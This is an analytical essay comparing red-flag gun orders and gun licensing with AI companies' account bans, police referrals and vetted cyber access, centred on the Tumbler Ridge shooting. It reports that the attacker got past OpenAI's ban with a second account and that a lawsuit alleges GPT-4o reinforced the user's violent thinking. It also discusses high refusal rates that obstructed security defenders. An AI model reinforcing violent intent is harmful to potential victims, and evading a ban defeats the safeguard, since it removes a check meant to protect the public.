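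Researchers have argued mostly about p, the share of suicide attempts that would have involved a gun. For its main Connecticut estimate, Swanson's team conjectured that p was 70%. The team also had a figure of 39%, from a statistical relationship between gun ownership and suicide methods across states, but thought it too low for people in such a dangerous condition. Miller and colleagues derived their 28% from the records of California handgun owners who died by suicide.

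| People under orders | Orders | Assumed share of attempts with a gun | Orders per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut (2017 study) | 762 | 70% | about 10 |
| Connecticut (2017 study) | 762 | 39% | about 20 |
| Connecticut, reworked by Miller and colleagues | 762 | 28% | 22 |
| Indiana (2019 study) | 395 | 39% | about 10 |
| Four states, Swanson and colleagues | 4,583 | 39% | 17 |
| Four states, Swanson and colleagues | 4,583 | 28% | 23 |

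Swanson's Indiana study reported one life saved for every ten removals and described this as similar to the Connecticut result. But the two studies arrived at ten using different assumptions. Under the 70% assumption that Swanson's team had used for Connecticut, the Indiana estimate would have been about one life saved for every five removals.

The number of attempts gets less attention than p and is probably less reliable. In the Connecticut data, about 157 of the 187 attempts are inferred from three deaths by methods that are rarely fatal. Without the one death by the least lethal of those methods, the same arithmetic gives 110 attempts and about 61 orders per death averted. With one more such death, it gives 264 attempts and about 14 orders. The estimate therefore has the odd property that an extra suicide by a rarely fatal method makes the orders look more effective.

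The 2024 study covers six times as many people but also depends on estimating suicide attempts from deaths. Swanson and colleagues found 45 suicides among 4,583 people in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington, 20 with a gun and 25 by other methods. From those 25 deaths, they estimated 794 attempts that nobody had observed. That would be roughly one attempt for every six people over about two years, well over ten times the national rate. Such a rate is possible for people in crisis, but the researchers could not calculate a margin of error. For the 2,850 people whose petitions mentioned a suicide risk, they estimated 13 to 18 orders per death averted.

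Some evidence in the 2024 study does not depend on counting attempts. Forty-five suicides among 4,583 people in two years is about thirty times the national rate, so the petitions were filed against people in real danger. Of those who died, 44% used a gun, compared with about 70% of men who die by suicide in the five states with the highest gun ownership, as one would expect if the orders kept guns from some people who would have used them. Eight of the 20 gun suicides happened while an order was in force. The other 12 happened after the person became eligible to get their guns back, and Swanson and colleagues suggest that courts should perhaps have renewed those orders.

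The method also leaves out anyone who got treatment because of an order and never attempted suicide, so it could understate the benefit. It seems likely that the orders prevent suicides and that preventing one takes tens of orders. The data do not support a more precise estimate.

### Suicide rates across whole states

If the orders save lives, suicide should also fall across a state once enough people are under them. In 2018 Aaron Kivisto and Peter Phalen tested this in Indiana and Connecticut using a method called synthetic control. They compared each state with a weighted mix of states that had no such law and whose suicide rates had followed the same path before the law passed. Gun suicides in Indiana were 7.5% lower over ten years than expected from the comparison. In Connecticut they were 13.7% lower after the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, when the police were using the law more.

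Total suicides fell in Indiana too. In Connecticut, however, a rise in suicides by other methods offset the fall in gun suicides. The study cannot show whether the same people switched methods or other suicides rose for unrelated reasons, but the Connecticut result is a reason to look at total deaths as well as gun deaths.

Later results are mixed. A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues found fewer total suicides where families and clinicians, as well as police, could petition. *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners*, a working paper that follows California voters from 2004 to 2021, estimates 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 handgun owners. Its margin of error runs from 9.7 fewer to about one more, so the true effect could be zero.

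*Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that red-flag laws in Massachusetts, New Jersey, New Mexico and Rhode Island prevented 675 gun suicides, with no measurable shift to other methods. It compares counties in those states, which had passed a red-flag law and no other gun law for at least a year, with counties in eight states that had passed no gun laws at all.

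That figure is too large to believe. It rests on a fall of 3.79 gun suicides per 100,000 people in the first year after the laws passed, but the average rate in those counties over the whole study was only 2.1, or about 370 gun suicides a year among the 17.8 million people covered. The laws would therefore have prevented more deaths in one year than normally occur. The effect also appears only in that year. The researchers chose their states carefully to separate the red-flag laws from other gun laws, but four states may be too few for a stable estimate.

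RAND rated the evidence on red-flag laws "inconclusive" in 2020. The last scheduled edition of its review, published in January 2026, covers 207 studies (RAND (2026)). Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that RAND now finds "limited" evidence that the laws reduce both gun suicides and suicides overall. That rating is one step above "inconclusive" and one step below "moderate", which is RAND's rating of the evidence for gun bans on people under domestic-violence restraining orders.

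### Violence against other people

The evidence on shootings of other people is weaker, although most of these laws exist because of such shootings. In 2019 Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 cases in California in which people had sought an order to prevent a mass shooting. None of the threatened shootings had taken place when the study was written. In 2022 April Zeoli and colleagues found that around a tenth of the petitions they examined in six states, 662 in all, involved threats against several people.

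These numbers show that people use the orders for threats of this kind, but not that the orders stopped any shootings. Most people who threaten a massacre never carry one out, with or without an order. Reason's *Red Flag Laws*, a sceptical account, quotes Zeoli's team conceding that there are probably "many more threats than completed events". If one in a hundred of the 662 would otherwise have gone ahead, the orders would have prevented six or seven mass shootings, but nobody knows the true rate.

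*Firearm Violence Following the Implementation of California's Gun Violence Restraining Order Law* (Pear, Wintemute and colleagues, 2022) found no significant reduction in gun assaults or gun self-harm in San Diego County from 2016 to 2019. Courts there issued 355 orders over those four years among 2.6 million people. At one death averted per 22 orders, that would prevent about four suicides a year, too few to distinguish from a large county's normal variation. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether the orders help the people who receive them, though it does show that a few hundred orders will not visibly change a county's level of violence.

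*Reduced Incidence of Arrest Following an Extreme Risk Protection Order* (Pear, Schleimer and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same state, followed individuals. It compared arrest rates among Californians in the six months before their order with rates while the order was in force and in the six months after it ended. Arrest rates were lower in both later periods. But police often seek an order because of an incident that also leads to an arrest, which raises the rate for the six months before the order. Arrests would probably have fallen afterwards even if the order had no effect.

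Rochford and Ashok (2026), in *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence*, applied synthetic control to ten states, counting every shooting from 2014 to 2021 that injured or killed someone. They found no change in Florida, Oregon, Vermont or Washington. In California, Delaware, Illinois and Maryland, no mix of other states matched the earlier trend well enough for a usable result. Shootings fell in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, mainly because of fewer non-fatal assaults, and the decline in Massachusetts reached almost 18% in the fourth year.

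Red-flag orders can hardly have caused a fall of that size. The estimated fall in the fourth year was about eight shootings per million residents, or more than 50 across the state, but people filed only 44 petitions in Massachusetts during the study period. Each petition would have had to prevent more than one shooting in that year alone. Rochford and Ashok recognise the problem and point to other explanations, including $25 million that Massachusetts spent on community programmes against violence.

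Findings conflict for Florida, which uses its law heavily. One 2024 study found that gun homicides there rose after the law, but were 11% lower than projected (Hoyt (2026), in *Ethical Considerations Related to Extreme Risk Protection Orders*). It detected no effect on gun suicides, the reverse of the pattern in most other research. Florida had the most petitions in the six-state sample, and without clearer findings from there, it is hard to say that red-flag laws reduce violence against others. They may well do so in individual cases, but such cases are too rare for the available studies to detect an effect.

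### What a refusal of AI access would share with an order

Where a red-flag order works, it does so by removing an unusually lethal means during a short crisis, often based on reports from people who know the person. It does not change what the person wants to do. A company that closes someone's AI account can copy some of this.

The lethality of the means matters most. In the formula for suicide, the benefit depends on the gap between g and r, the chance of death with a gun and without one. The equivalent for AI is the gap between an attack's chance of success with a frontier model and with the next best alternative. Nobody has measured either chance. For a planned shooting the gap is probably small, because a man who loses his account still has his rifle, and much of what a chatbot could tell him is ordinary information. For a biological attack the gap might be large, if the model supplies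 expertise that the attacker cannot get elsewhere. But that gap would shrink as open-weight models catch up, whereas a gun is about as lethal today as it was in 1999.

Most of the harms that worry AI companies also don't fit the pattern of a passing crisis. Suicidal crises are often short, which is why a delay can save a life, but more than half the gun suicides in the four-state study happened after the order had ended. Someone planning an attack may be far more patient. The British Columbia killings followed months of planning. A two-week suspension might help with a user who is typing about killing someone tonight, but for a patient attacker the company would need a longer ban and some way to decide when to end it. Courts already face that problem when deciding whether to renew orders, and Swanson and colleagues propose assessing the person's risk before an order lapses.

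A company can suspend and restore an account with almost no effort, and without sending armed officers to anyone's home. It could therefore reasonably suspend people on weaker evidence than a court would accept, provided that it restored the accounts of those who turned out to be harmless. The suspensions could easily carry an expiry date, as red-flag orders do, which would distinguish them from the lifelong bans of section 922(g).

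An AI company knows much less about a person than his family does, or at least knows different things. A wife can tell a court that her husband has bought ammunition and stopped sleeping. The company sees only what he types, which may be franker than anything he tells his wife, but it may not be able to tell a threat from a scene in a novel. Even knowing someone well is not always enough to prove that he is dangerous. Relatives who petitioned in Colorado got an order only 15% of the time, perhaps because they lacked the training to present evidence or because some of the petitions were weak.

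A red-flag order also reaches further than an account ban. Once the order is in the background-check system, every licensed dealer in the country should refuse the sale. An account ban binds only the company that issued it, so the banned person can open an account with a competitor the same day, and the competitor will not know about the ban. An AI equivalent of a red-flag order would require companies to share the names of people they ban, or a court to order every company to refuse service.

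A red-flag order also leads to in-person contact. In Connecticut, more than half the people under orders ended up in an emergency department, and some of the benefit may come from the treatment that followed. A person who loses an AI account gets an email, and if the company does nothing else, it has removed a tool but lost its only way to monitor someone it believed to be dangerous. A police referral is closer to a red-flag order because it can lead to an in-person visit.

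Red-flag orders also reach only people whom someone has noticed. Pattani (2026), in *It's Hard To Predict Who Will Be Suicidal*, reports that some mental health experts favour broad protections that do not depend on judging an individual's risk. Waiting periods for gun purchases are one example. RAND rates the evidence that they reduce gun suicides as "moderate", which is higher than its rating for the evidence on red-flag orders. The AI counterpart is a model that refuses to help anyone with an attack, including people who have never aroused suspicion. Such refusals are least useful against cyberattacks, where harmless and malicious requests can look the same.

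## AI companies' bans on individual users

The account ban is the closest thing AI companies have to a red-flag order. A company can also refer a user to the police if it thinks they may harm someone. Most public information about these decisions comes from OpenAI, which has had to explain itself to Canadian ministers and to the courts since February 2026, when a user it had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Anthropic also closes accounts, but its bans have drawn attention because of complaints from users with Russian documents.

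### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI begins with automated scanning, using classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists, and tools that match content against known illegal material.

When the software flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI uses people for this step because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying what the user meant. OpenAI's earlier *Helping people when they need it most* describes the reviewers as a small team authorized to ban accounts. The team may be too small, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny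 group has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up.

OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately if a breach is serious enough. It may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal to OpenAI.

Investigators assess the risk against a set of criteria only when the activity points to serious real-world harm. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

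*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes two milder steps that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. A pause is closer than a ban to the short emergency stage of a red-flag order. But *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the announcement does not define the warning signs.

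Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, provided they have linked their own account to the teenager's. Unlike OpenAI, a parent can check whether there is a gun in the house.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's systems flagged the future attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, and the company banned it. In a statement quoted in 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, OpenAI confirmed that it had considered telling the police. It decided against it because the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", its threshold at the time. The company also said it was cautious in general because reporting people too readily intrudes on their privacy, and unannounced police visits can be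 distressing.

The attacker then got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has systems to stop banned users from returning, but they missed the second account. The company found it only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had publicly named the attacker, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 the attacker, who was 18, shot and killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI met provincial officials the next day, in a meeting arranged before the attack, and the province says the company did not mention the account. The province also says that, the day after the meeting, OpenAI asked for a contact at the RCMP. The company describes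 this as reaching out "proactively".

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that police had already been to the home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health, and had apprehended her more than once for assessment. They had also seized guns from the house a couple of years earlier, but returned them after a successful court petition. Her own firearms licence had expired, in 2024 as far as the RCMP's provincial commander could recall, when she would have been about 16.

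The commander said officers had never seized, and so had never returned, either of the two guns they believed she had used. The shotgun fired at the home was not registered, and three days after the attack the police did not know where the main gun used at the school had come from. Her mother had a valid licence but no guns registered to it, and Canada does not require owners to register every type of gun. An expired licence and an earlier seizure did not keep guns away from her, and neither would have shown up in any check that OpenAI runs.

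### What the lawsuits allege

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, and another 30 followed in September. British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September. The Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026), in the column *AI & Law*, separates two claims in the litigation. One is that OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police after it detected a danger. The other is that ChatGPT, in particular its GPT-4o model, was a defective product that went along with and reinforced the user's violent thinking.

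OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not call the police. The dispute is about who decided not to call them, and why. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes about a dozen employees reviewing the account, some of whom wanted to contact the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), British Columbia alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, and it relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved, and no court has tested any of these claims.

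The public has not seen the chat logs either. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company refused British Columbia's request for them. In September, Mother Jones published what it presented as exchanges between the attacker and the chatbot, but *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Without the logs, outsiders cannot judge whether the June 2025 messages were vague enough to excuse OpenAI's silence.

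Altman wrote to the community in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not contacted the police. Jeong points out that apologizing does not mean accepting legal responsibility. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the shooting involves the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. OpenAI is arguing about where to hold the trial, but the institutions it cites also had a chance to prevent the attack.

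### A ban without a report, and a report without a ban

The ban closed one account, and the attacker opened another. It could not affect the guns in the house. Canada has laws that could have, but someone has to use them. Police there can seize guns without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to think that someone's possession of them is a safety risk. A judge then reviews the seizure within 30 days and can prohibit the person from having guns for up to five years. Under a 2023 law, anyone can also ask a court for an emergency order of up to 30 days, so in principle an OpenAI employee could have applied. Under such an order, the court can tell the person's housemates to store their own guns elsewhere.

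The province's lawsuit claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". There is good reason to think a call would have helped. Officers already had a file of mental health visits and had once removed guns from that address, so they would probably have taken a report of conversations about gun violence seriously.

But the police already had most of that information, and the guns had still gone back to the house. At least one of the weapons was unregistered, so officers would have had to search for it. The attack came in February, eight months after the ban, so an emergency order made in June 2025 would have expired long before then, and only a longer prohibition would still have been in force. On the public facts, a referral had some chance of preventing the attack and the ban had very little.

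If a company reports a user to the police without banning them, the user can keep asking the model for help, and the company is responsible for whatever the model gets wrong in that time. But the company can also keep monitoring the user, whereas a ban ends the monitoring and warns the user. OpenAI says its bans make clear to people that they have crossed a line, and it aims to impose them at once, so the police will often be visiting someone who already knows that the company has noticed. The warning may not matter with an impulsive person, but a patient one can move to a competitor or an open-weight model and be more careful there. Leaving the account open for a few days might make sense if the police ask for it and the model refuses to give any useful help in the meantime.

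*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which a referral led to a user's detention and monitoring, outcomes a ban could not have produced. A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy.

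His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is fair, because prompts alone may not show whether the man was describing a plan or writing a story, or whether the chatbot was encouraging him.

### A lower threshold for calling the police

OpenAI changed its referral rule about two weeks after the attack. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February with a list of changes. A user no longer has to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of the violence before the company will consider a referral, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI set up a direct contact with the RCMP and enlisted experts to help assess flagged cases. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the company also promised to get better at detecting banned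 users who return.

The wording of OpenAI's threshold for referring an account has hardly changed. In June 2025 the company looked for an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm", and since April 2026 it has described the test as an "imminent and credible risk of harm". But a user now has to reveal less before OpenAI treats the risk as imminent. The Logic quotes the company's statement that it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

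It is odd that the company can promise this, because the attack was eight months away and the danger was not imminent in any ordinary sense. Either OpenAI now uses "imminent" to cover dangers that may be months off, or the messages were more alarming than its original decision implied. The chat logs would help show which is true.

OpenAI reported in its post of 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. As Rijo notes, it gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers cannot tell how much the new threshold has raised the number. OpenAI also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries were involved, or how many cases led to an arrest.

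OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from government agencies in the first half of 2026. The 200 police referrals fall outside that period, but OpenAI now appears to contact the police in urgent cases far more often than they contact it. The page also lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such material in those six months, a rate around 300 times that of the police referrals.

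Part of the gap must reflect how common each kind of material is and how easily software can recognise it. Software can match an image to one already on file, but a threat has to be interpreted. Federal law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, while companies largely decide for themselves whether to refer users to the police over violence.

### Compared with a red-flag order

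Red-flag orders and account bans both rest on a judgement about a person's future behaviour, but they use different evidence and take away different things.

| | Red-flag order | OpenAI ban | OpenAI police referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the alarm | Usually the police, sometimes family | Software that scans the user's messages and behaviour | The same software, then a reviewer |
| Who decides | A judge | OpenAI staff | OpenAI staff decide whether to report; the police decide what to do |
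| What they must find | Danger to self or others | A serious breach of OpenAI's rules | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| What the person loses | Guns, and the right to buy more | Access to ChatGPT | Nothing directly, though a search, seizure or arrest may follow |

Police officers and relatives who seek red-flag orders can draw on what they have seen of the person's life. OpenAI's reviewers have only the text of the user's chats, and they may not know the user's real name, who else is in the house, or whether there is a gun.

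On the other hand, software can flag people whose families have missed the signs or are too afraid to act. It can also flag them early, as OpenAI had its warning eight months before the attack. Few petitioners for a red-flag order get that much time.

The two methods work best in sequence. In most states a company cannot petition for a red-flag order, but it can give the police information for a petition, and the police can add what they know about the person's history and guns. A judge would then decide, and a hearing could reveal any mistakes the company had made. This works only if the company makes the referral and the police read it.

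### What companies are being asked to do

Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to AI companies on 3 December 2026 asking them to do more than call the police. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) lists the five safeguards the group requested. Apart from blocking dangerous information, the most distinctive is a "crisis protocol". If a user showed an interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot would switch into a mode that the user could not undo by calling the conversation role play. This closes an obvious loophole, but it will also restrict some novelists.

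The group would also let companies report serious threats to mental health crisis teams instead of the police, which would partly address OpenAI's concern about officers arriving unannounced. The prosecutors want each company to publish its firearm safety policies in one place and to audit them for as long as the service runs.

Critics complain that OpenAI's rules forbid using ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use" without mentioning firearms, and that no policy requires the company to alert the police when users indicate a plan to hurt someone. OpenAI does notify the police when its own staff judge a risk to be imminent and credible, but it cited the same standard when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

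KLVI's *AI Report* (2026) describes a report by the American gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety, which claims that AI is making mass shootings worse and calls for stronger safeguards. The Everytown report's main example is a former Florida State University student accused of using a chatbot to plan a shooting that killed two people. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its complaint alleges that ChatGPT supplied information about earlier mass shootings and the lethality of weapons. OpenAI denies the claims. A few such cases cannot show that AI has made shootings more common, since people planning attacks today are likely to use chatbots for the same reasons everyone else does.

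Whether the law should require companies to report is still unsettled. In February the Canadian government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices, and it later reconvened a panel of advisers on online harms, according to The Logic. According to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026), chatbot companies in the United States have no clear legal duty to report violent plans that users disclose to them. Jeong finds no general duty to report such plans in Korean law either, and notes that a company there could face a privacy claim if it reported someone without sufficient cause. The privacy expert Sharon Bauer told 1130 NewsRadio that a company in Canada may disclose personal information without consent when there is an imminent risk of serious bodily harm.

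Jeong also identifies a problem for any duty to report. A company that scans conversations takes on some control over the danger, so a court may hold it more responsible than a company that never looked. If liability depends only on what a company has detected, the easiest way to avoid it is to detect less. A duty to report would therefore need some minimum standard of monitoring, and monitoring everybody greatly reduces privacy. The audits the prosecutors demand would at least expose a company that had stopped monitoring.

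### Whether bans reduce harm

Nobody has published a measurement of whether account bans prevent violence. OpenAI says its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but as evidence it links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian case, in which the accused man denies guilt, and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

OpenAI's own research suggests that bans may achieve little against organised groups. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that a single operation may use several AI models at different stages. Closing one account may delay such a group by only an afternoon. Refusing gun sales did some good in California even though guns were available from other sources, but finding another gun is slower, more expensive and more likely to lead to an arrest than opening another account.

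Researchers could test the effect of referrals by using a change in the rule, much as the California team did to test the ban on gun buyers with violent misdemeanours. Before February 2026, OpenAI banned some users without reporting them because they did not meet its threshold for referral at the time. Similar users meet the new threshold, so the company now reports them. Comparing later arrests in the two groups would give a first estimate of what a referral adds to a ban.

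The numbers would be small, and few people in either group would ever have attacked anyone, so the study might need to cover several years of cases or measure a broader outcome than killings. It would also require matching accounts to real people, which raises privacy problems, and only OpenAI has the records needed to start.

OpenAI does not publish how many people it bans for violence, or how many banned users it later catches on a second account. The second number would give outsiders a lower limit on how often bans fail. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" and anonymised examples. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including the number of bans, a breakdown of referrals by country, or the error rate of the system that estimates users' ages.

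## Licences and vetted access

Category bans, red-flag orders and account bans allow access by default, whereas a licence requires approval first, so any doubt counts against the applicant. A licence requirement would have made the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account of little use, because a new account starts without approval. But the attacker used ordinary ChatGPT, which needs no approval, and a licence protects only the capabilities it covers.

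### What a gun buyer has to do

A dealer's background check normally takes minutes. In a licensing state, the buyer must first apply to the police for a permit. Connecticut has required this since 1995. Applicants there give fingerprints, pass a background check and take at least eight hours of safety training. The same law raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21. Some states also impose a delay, such as Hawaii, which issues no permit until 14 days after the application.

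Police reviewing an application for a purchase licence mostly look for the same disqualifying facts as the dealer's background check, and applicants generally don't have to give a good reason for wanting a gun. So the licence changes how closely someone checks the buyer more than it changes who qualifies.

### Connecticut and Missouri

The best-known evidence on licensing comes from Connecticut. Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015) used synthetic control on data from 1984 to 2005, comparing Connecticut with a weighted mix of states drawn from 39 that had no licensing law. In the ten years after Connecticut's law, its gun homicide rate was 40% lower than that of the weighted mix. Homicides without a gun showed no such fall, so a general decline in violence is an unlikely explanation.

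There are good reasons to doubt the size of that figure. Rhode Island made up nearly three-quarters of the mix and has about a million people, so a few extra killings change its rate noticeably. Critics also objected that the gap depended on ending the study in 2005. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of research that uses the method, reports that a simpler, unweighted comparison of Connecticut with the other states found a smaller reduction.

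McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020) dealt with the end date by following Connecticut to 2017. They estimated a smaller reduction in gun homicide, 28%, and that gun suicide was 33% lower than expected. They also studied Missouri, which in 2007 repealed a 1921 rule requiring handgun buyers to get a permit from the county sheriff. After the repeal, gun homicide was 47% higher than in Missouri's synthetic counterpart, and gun suicide was 24% higher.

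Gun deaths fell when one state adopted a licence and rose when Missouri dropped its own, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone. But the Missouri bill that ended the permit also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence, which could have raised killings by itself. The later years also include a surge of homicides in St Louis after 2014 that had other likely causes. An earlier study of Missouri, using death certificates up to 2010, found that gun homicide rose by about a quarter.

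The suicide results have a similar weakness. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult Suicides by Firearms* linked the repeal to more gun suicides among young adults. But Missouri's rate of young adult suicide by other methods had already risen above the comparison states' rate in 2006, a year before the repeal, so something else was probably changing in Missouri too.

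Two states are also very few to base a policy on. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* used national data for 1976 to 2022 and compared changes within each state over time. Permit laws were associated with an 18.3% lower rate of gun homicide, while background checks at the point of sale, without a permit, were associated with no reduction. The researchers declined to call this cause and effect, because states whose gun homicide is already falling may be the ones that pass permit laws. If licences do reduce gun homicide, 18% seems a safer estimate than 40%, since it does not depend on one state's history. Iowa and North Carolina have repealed their permit laws since 2021, so researchers will have two more cases to study.

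### Why a licence might do more than a check at the counter

Federal law requires no background check when one private individual sells a gun to another. The evidence that extending checks to these sales reduces gun deaths is weak. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* (Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2023) found that Oregon had 0.80 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people each year than its synthetic counterpart, but this result changed with the modelling choices and was hard to tell from normal variation. Earlier studies of five other states had also found no clear effect. Kagawa and colleagues concluded that extending checks to private sales, at least as states now do it, is not enough by itself to cut a state's gun deaths significantly.

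One explanation is that a dealer may go ahead with a sale if the FBI has not finished the check after three business days, as *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* notes. The man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015 got his pistol this way, although a drug record should have stopped him. Under a licensing law, the buyer cannot get a gun until the check is finished.

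Another is that the buyer has to deal with the police in person. A woman buying a pistol for a boyfriend with a felony conviction may be willing to lie on a form in a shop, but less willing to leave her fingerprints at a police station. Consistent with this, after Missouri's repeal, the share of guns recovered by police that dealers in the state had originally sold rose from a little over half to more than 70%. A licence also helps honest private sellers, who only have to ask to see it.

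Finally, the trouble and delay put people off. Some of them are in a passing crisis, but most would never have hurt anyone. Nobody has measured these effects separately, which matters for AI because some are easier to reproduce than others. A company can copy the identity check and the refusal to act on incomplete information at modest cost. But if much of the benefit comes from fewer people having guns, AI licensing would have to discourage many honest users to have the same effect.

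### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent harm had also obstructed legitimate security work, because harmful and legitimate requests look alike. Defenders were meeting high refusal rates on all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Under the programme, verified users get fewer refusals from the same model.

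Individuals prove who they are with a government ID through Persona, an identity-checking company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as the health of the user's device. Organisations may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the model.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests, and said the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August the company set up two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue lowers the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, which will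 also write working attacks for authorised tests.

Red approval unlocks far more advanced cyber work than Blue approval does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2.0% under Blue, barely more than the 1.5% it completed with its ordinary safeguards.

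Only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue, but Blue does not reduce refusals on the company's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Those models therefore refuse an independent researcher who has passed every check as often as they refuse an unvetted user with a paid account.

OpenAI attaches approval to an account, so anyone who steals the account gets the approval with it. To make theft harder, the company requires individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy or type into a fake website. The rule took effect on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to comply. Members without a key go back to standard access and keep their ordinary ChatGPT account. This is much milder than failing to get a gun licence, because they can still use a very capable model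 for everything else.

Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* raises a practical difficulty with hardware passkeys. If a person must touch the key for every request, software cannot run unattended, but if one touch covers a whole session, a thief can steal the session instead.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos Preview, from the public and initially gave it to a much shorter list of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could find the flaws in their own products first (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). Anthropic called this Project Glasswing.

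Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 more partners from over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners all maintain software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, so the first 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them.

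Anthropic has since opened Mythos to applicants. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access is open to individuals, who show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access, for staging authorised attacks, is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 people in each. Specialized Access covers up to 25 people testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

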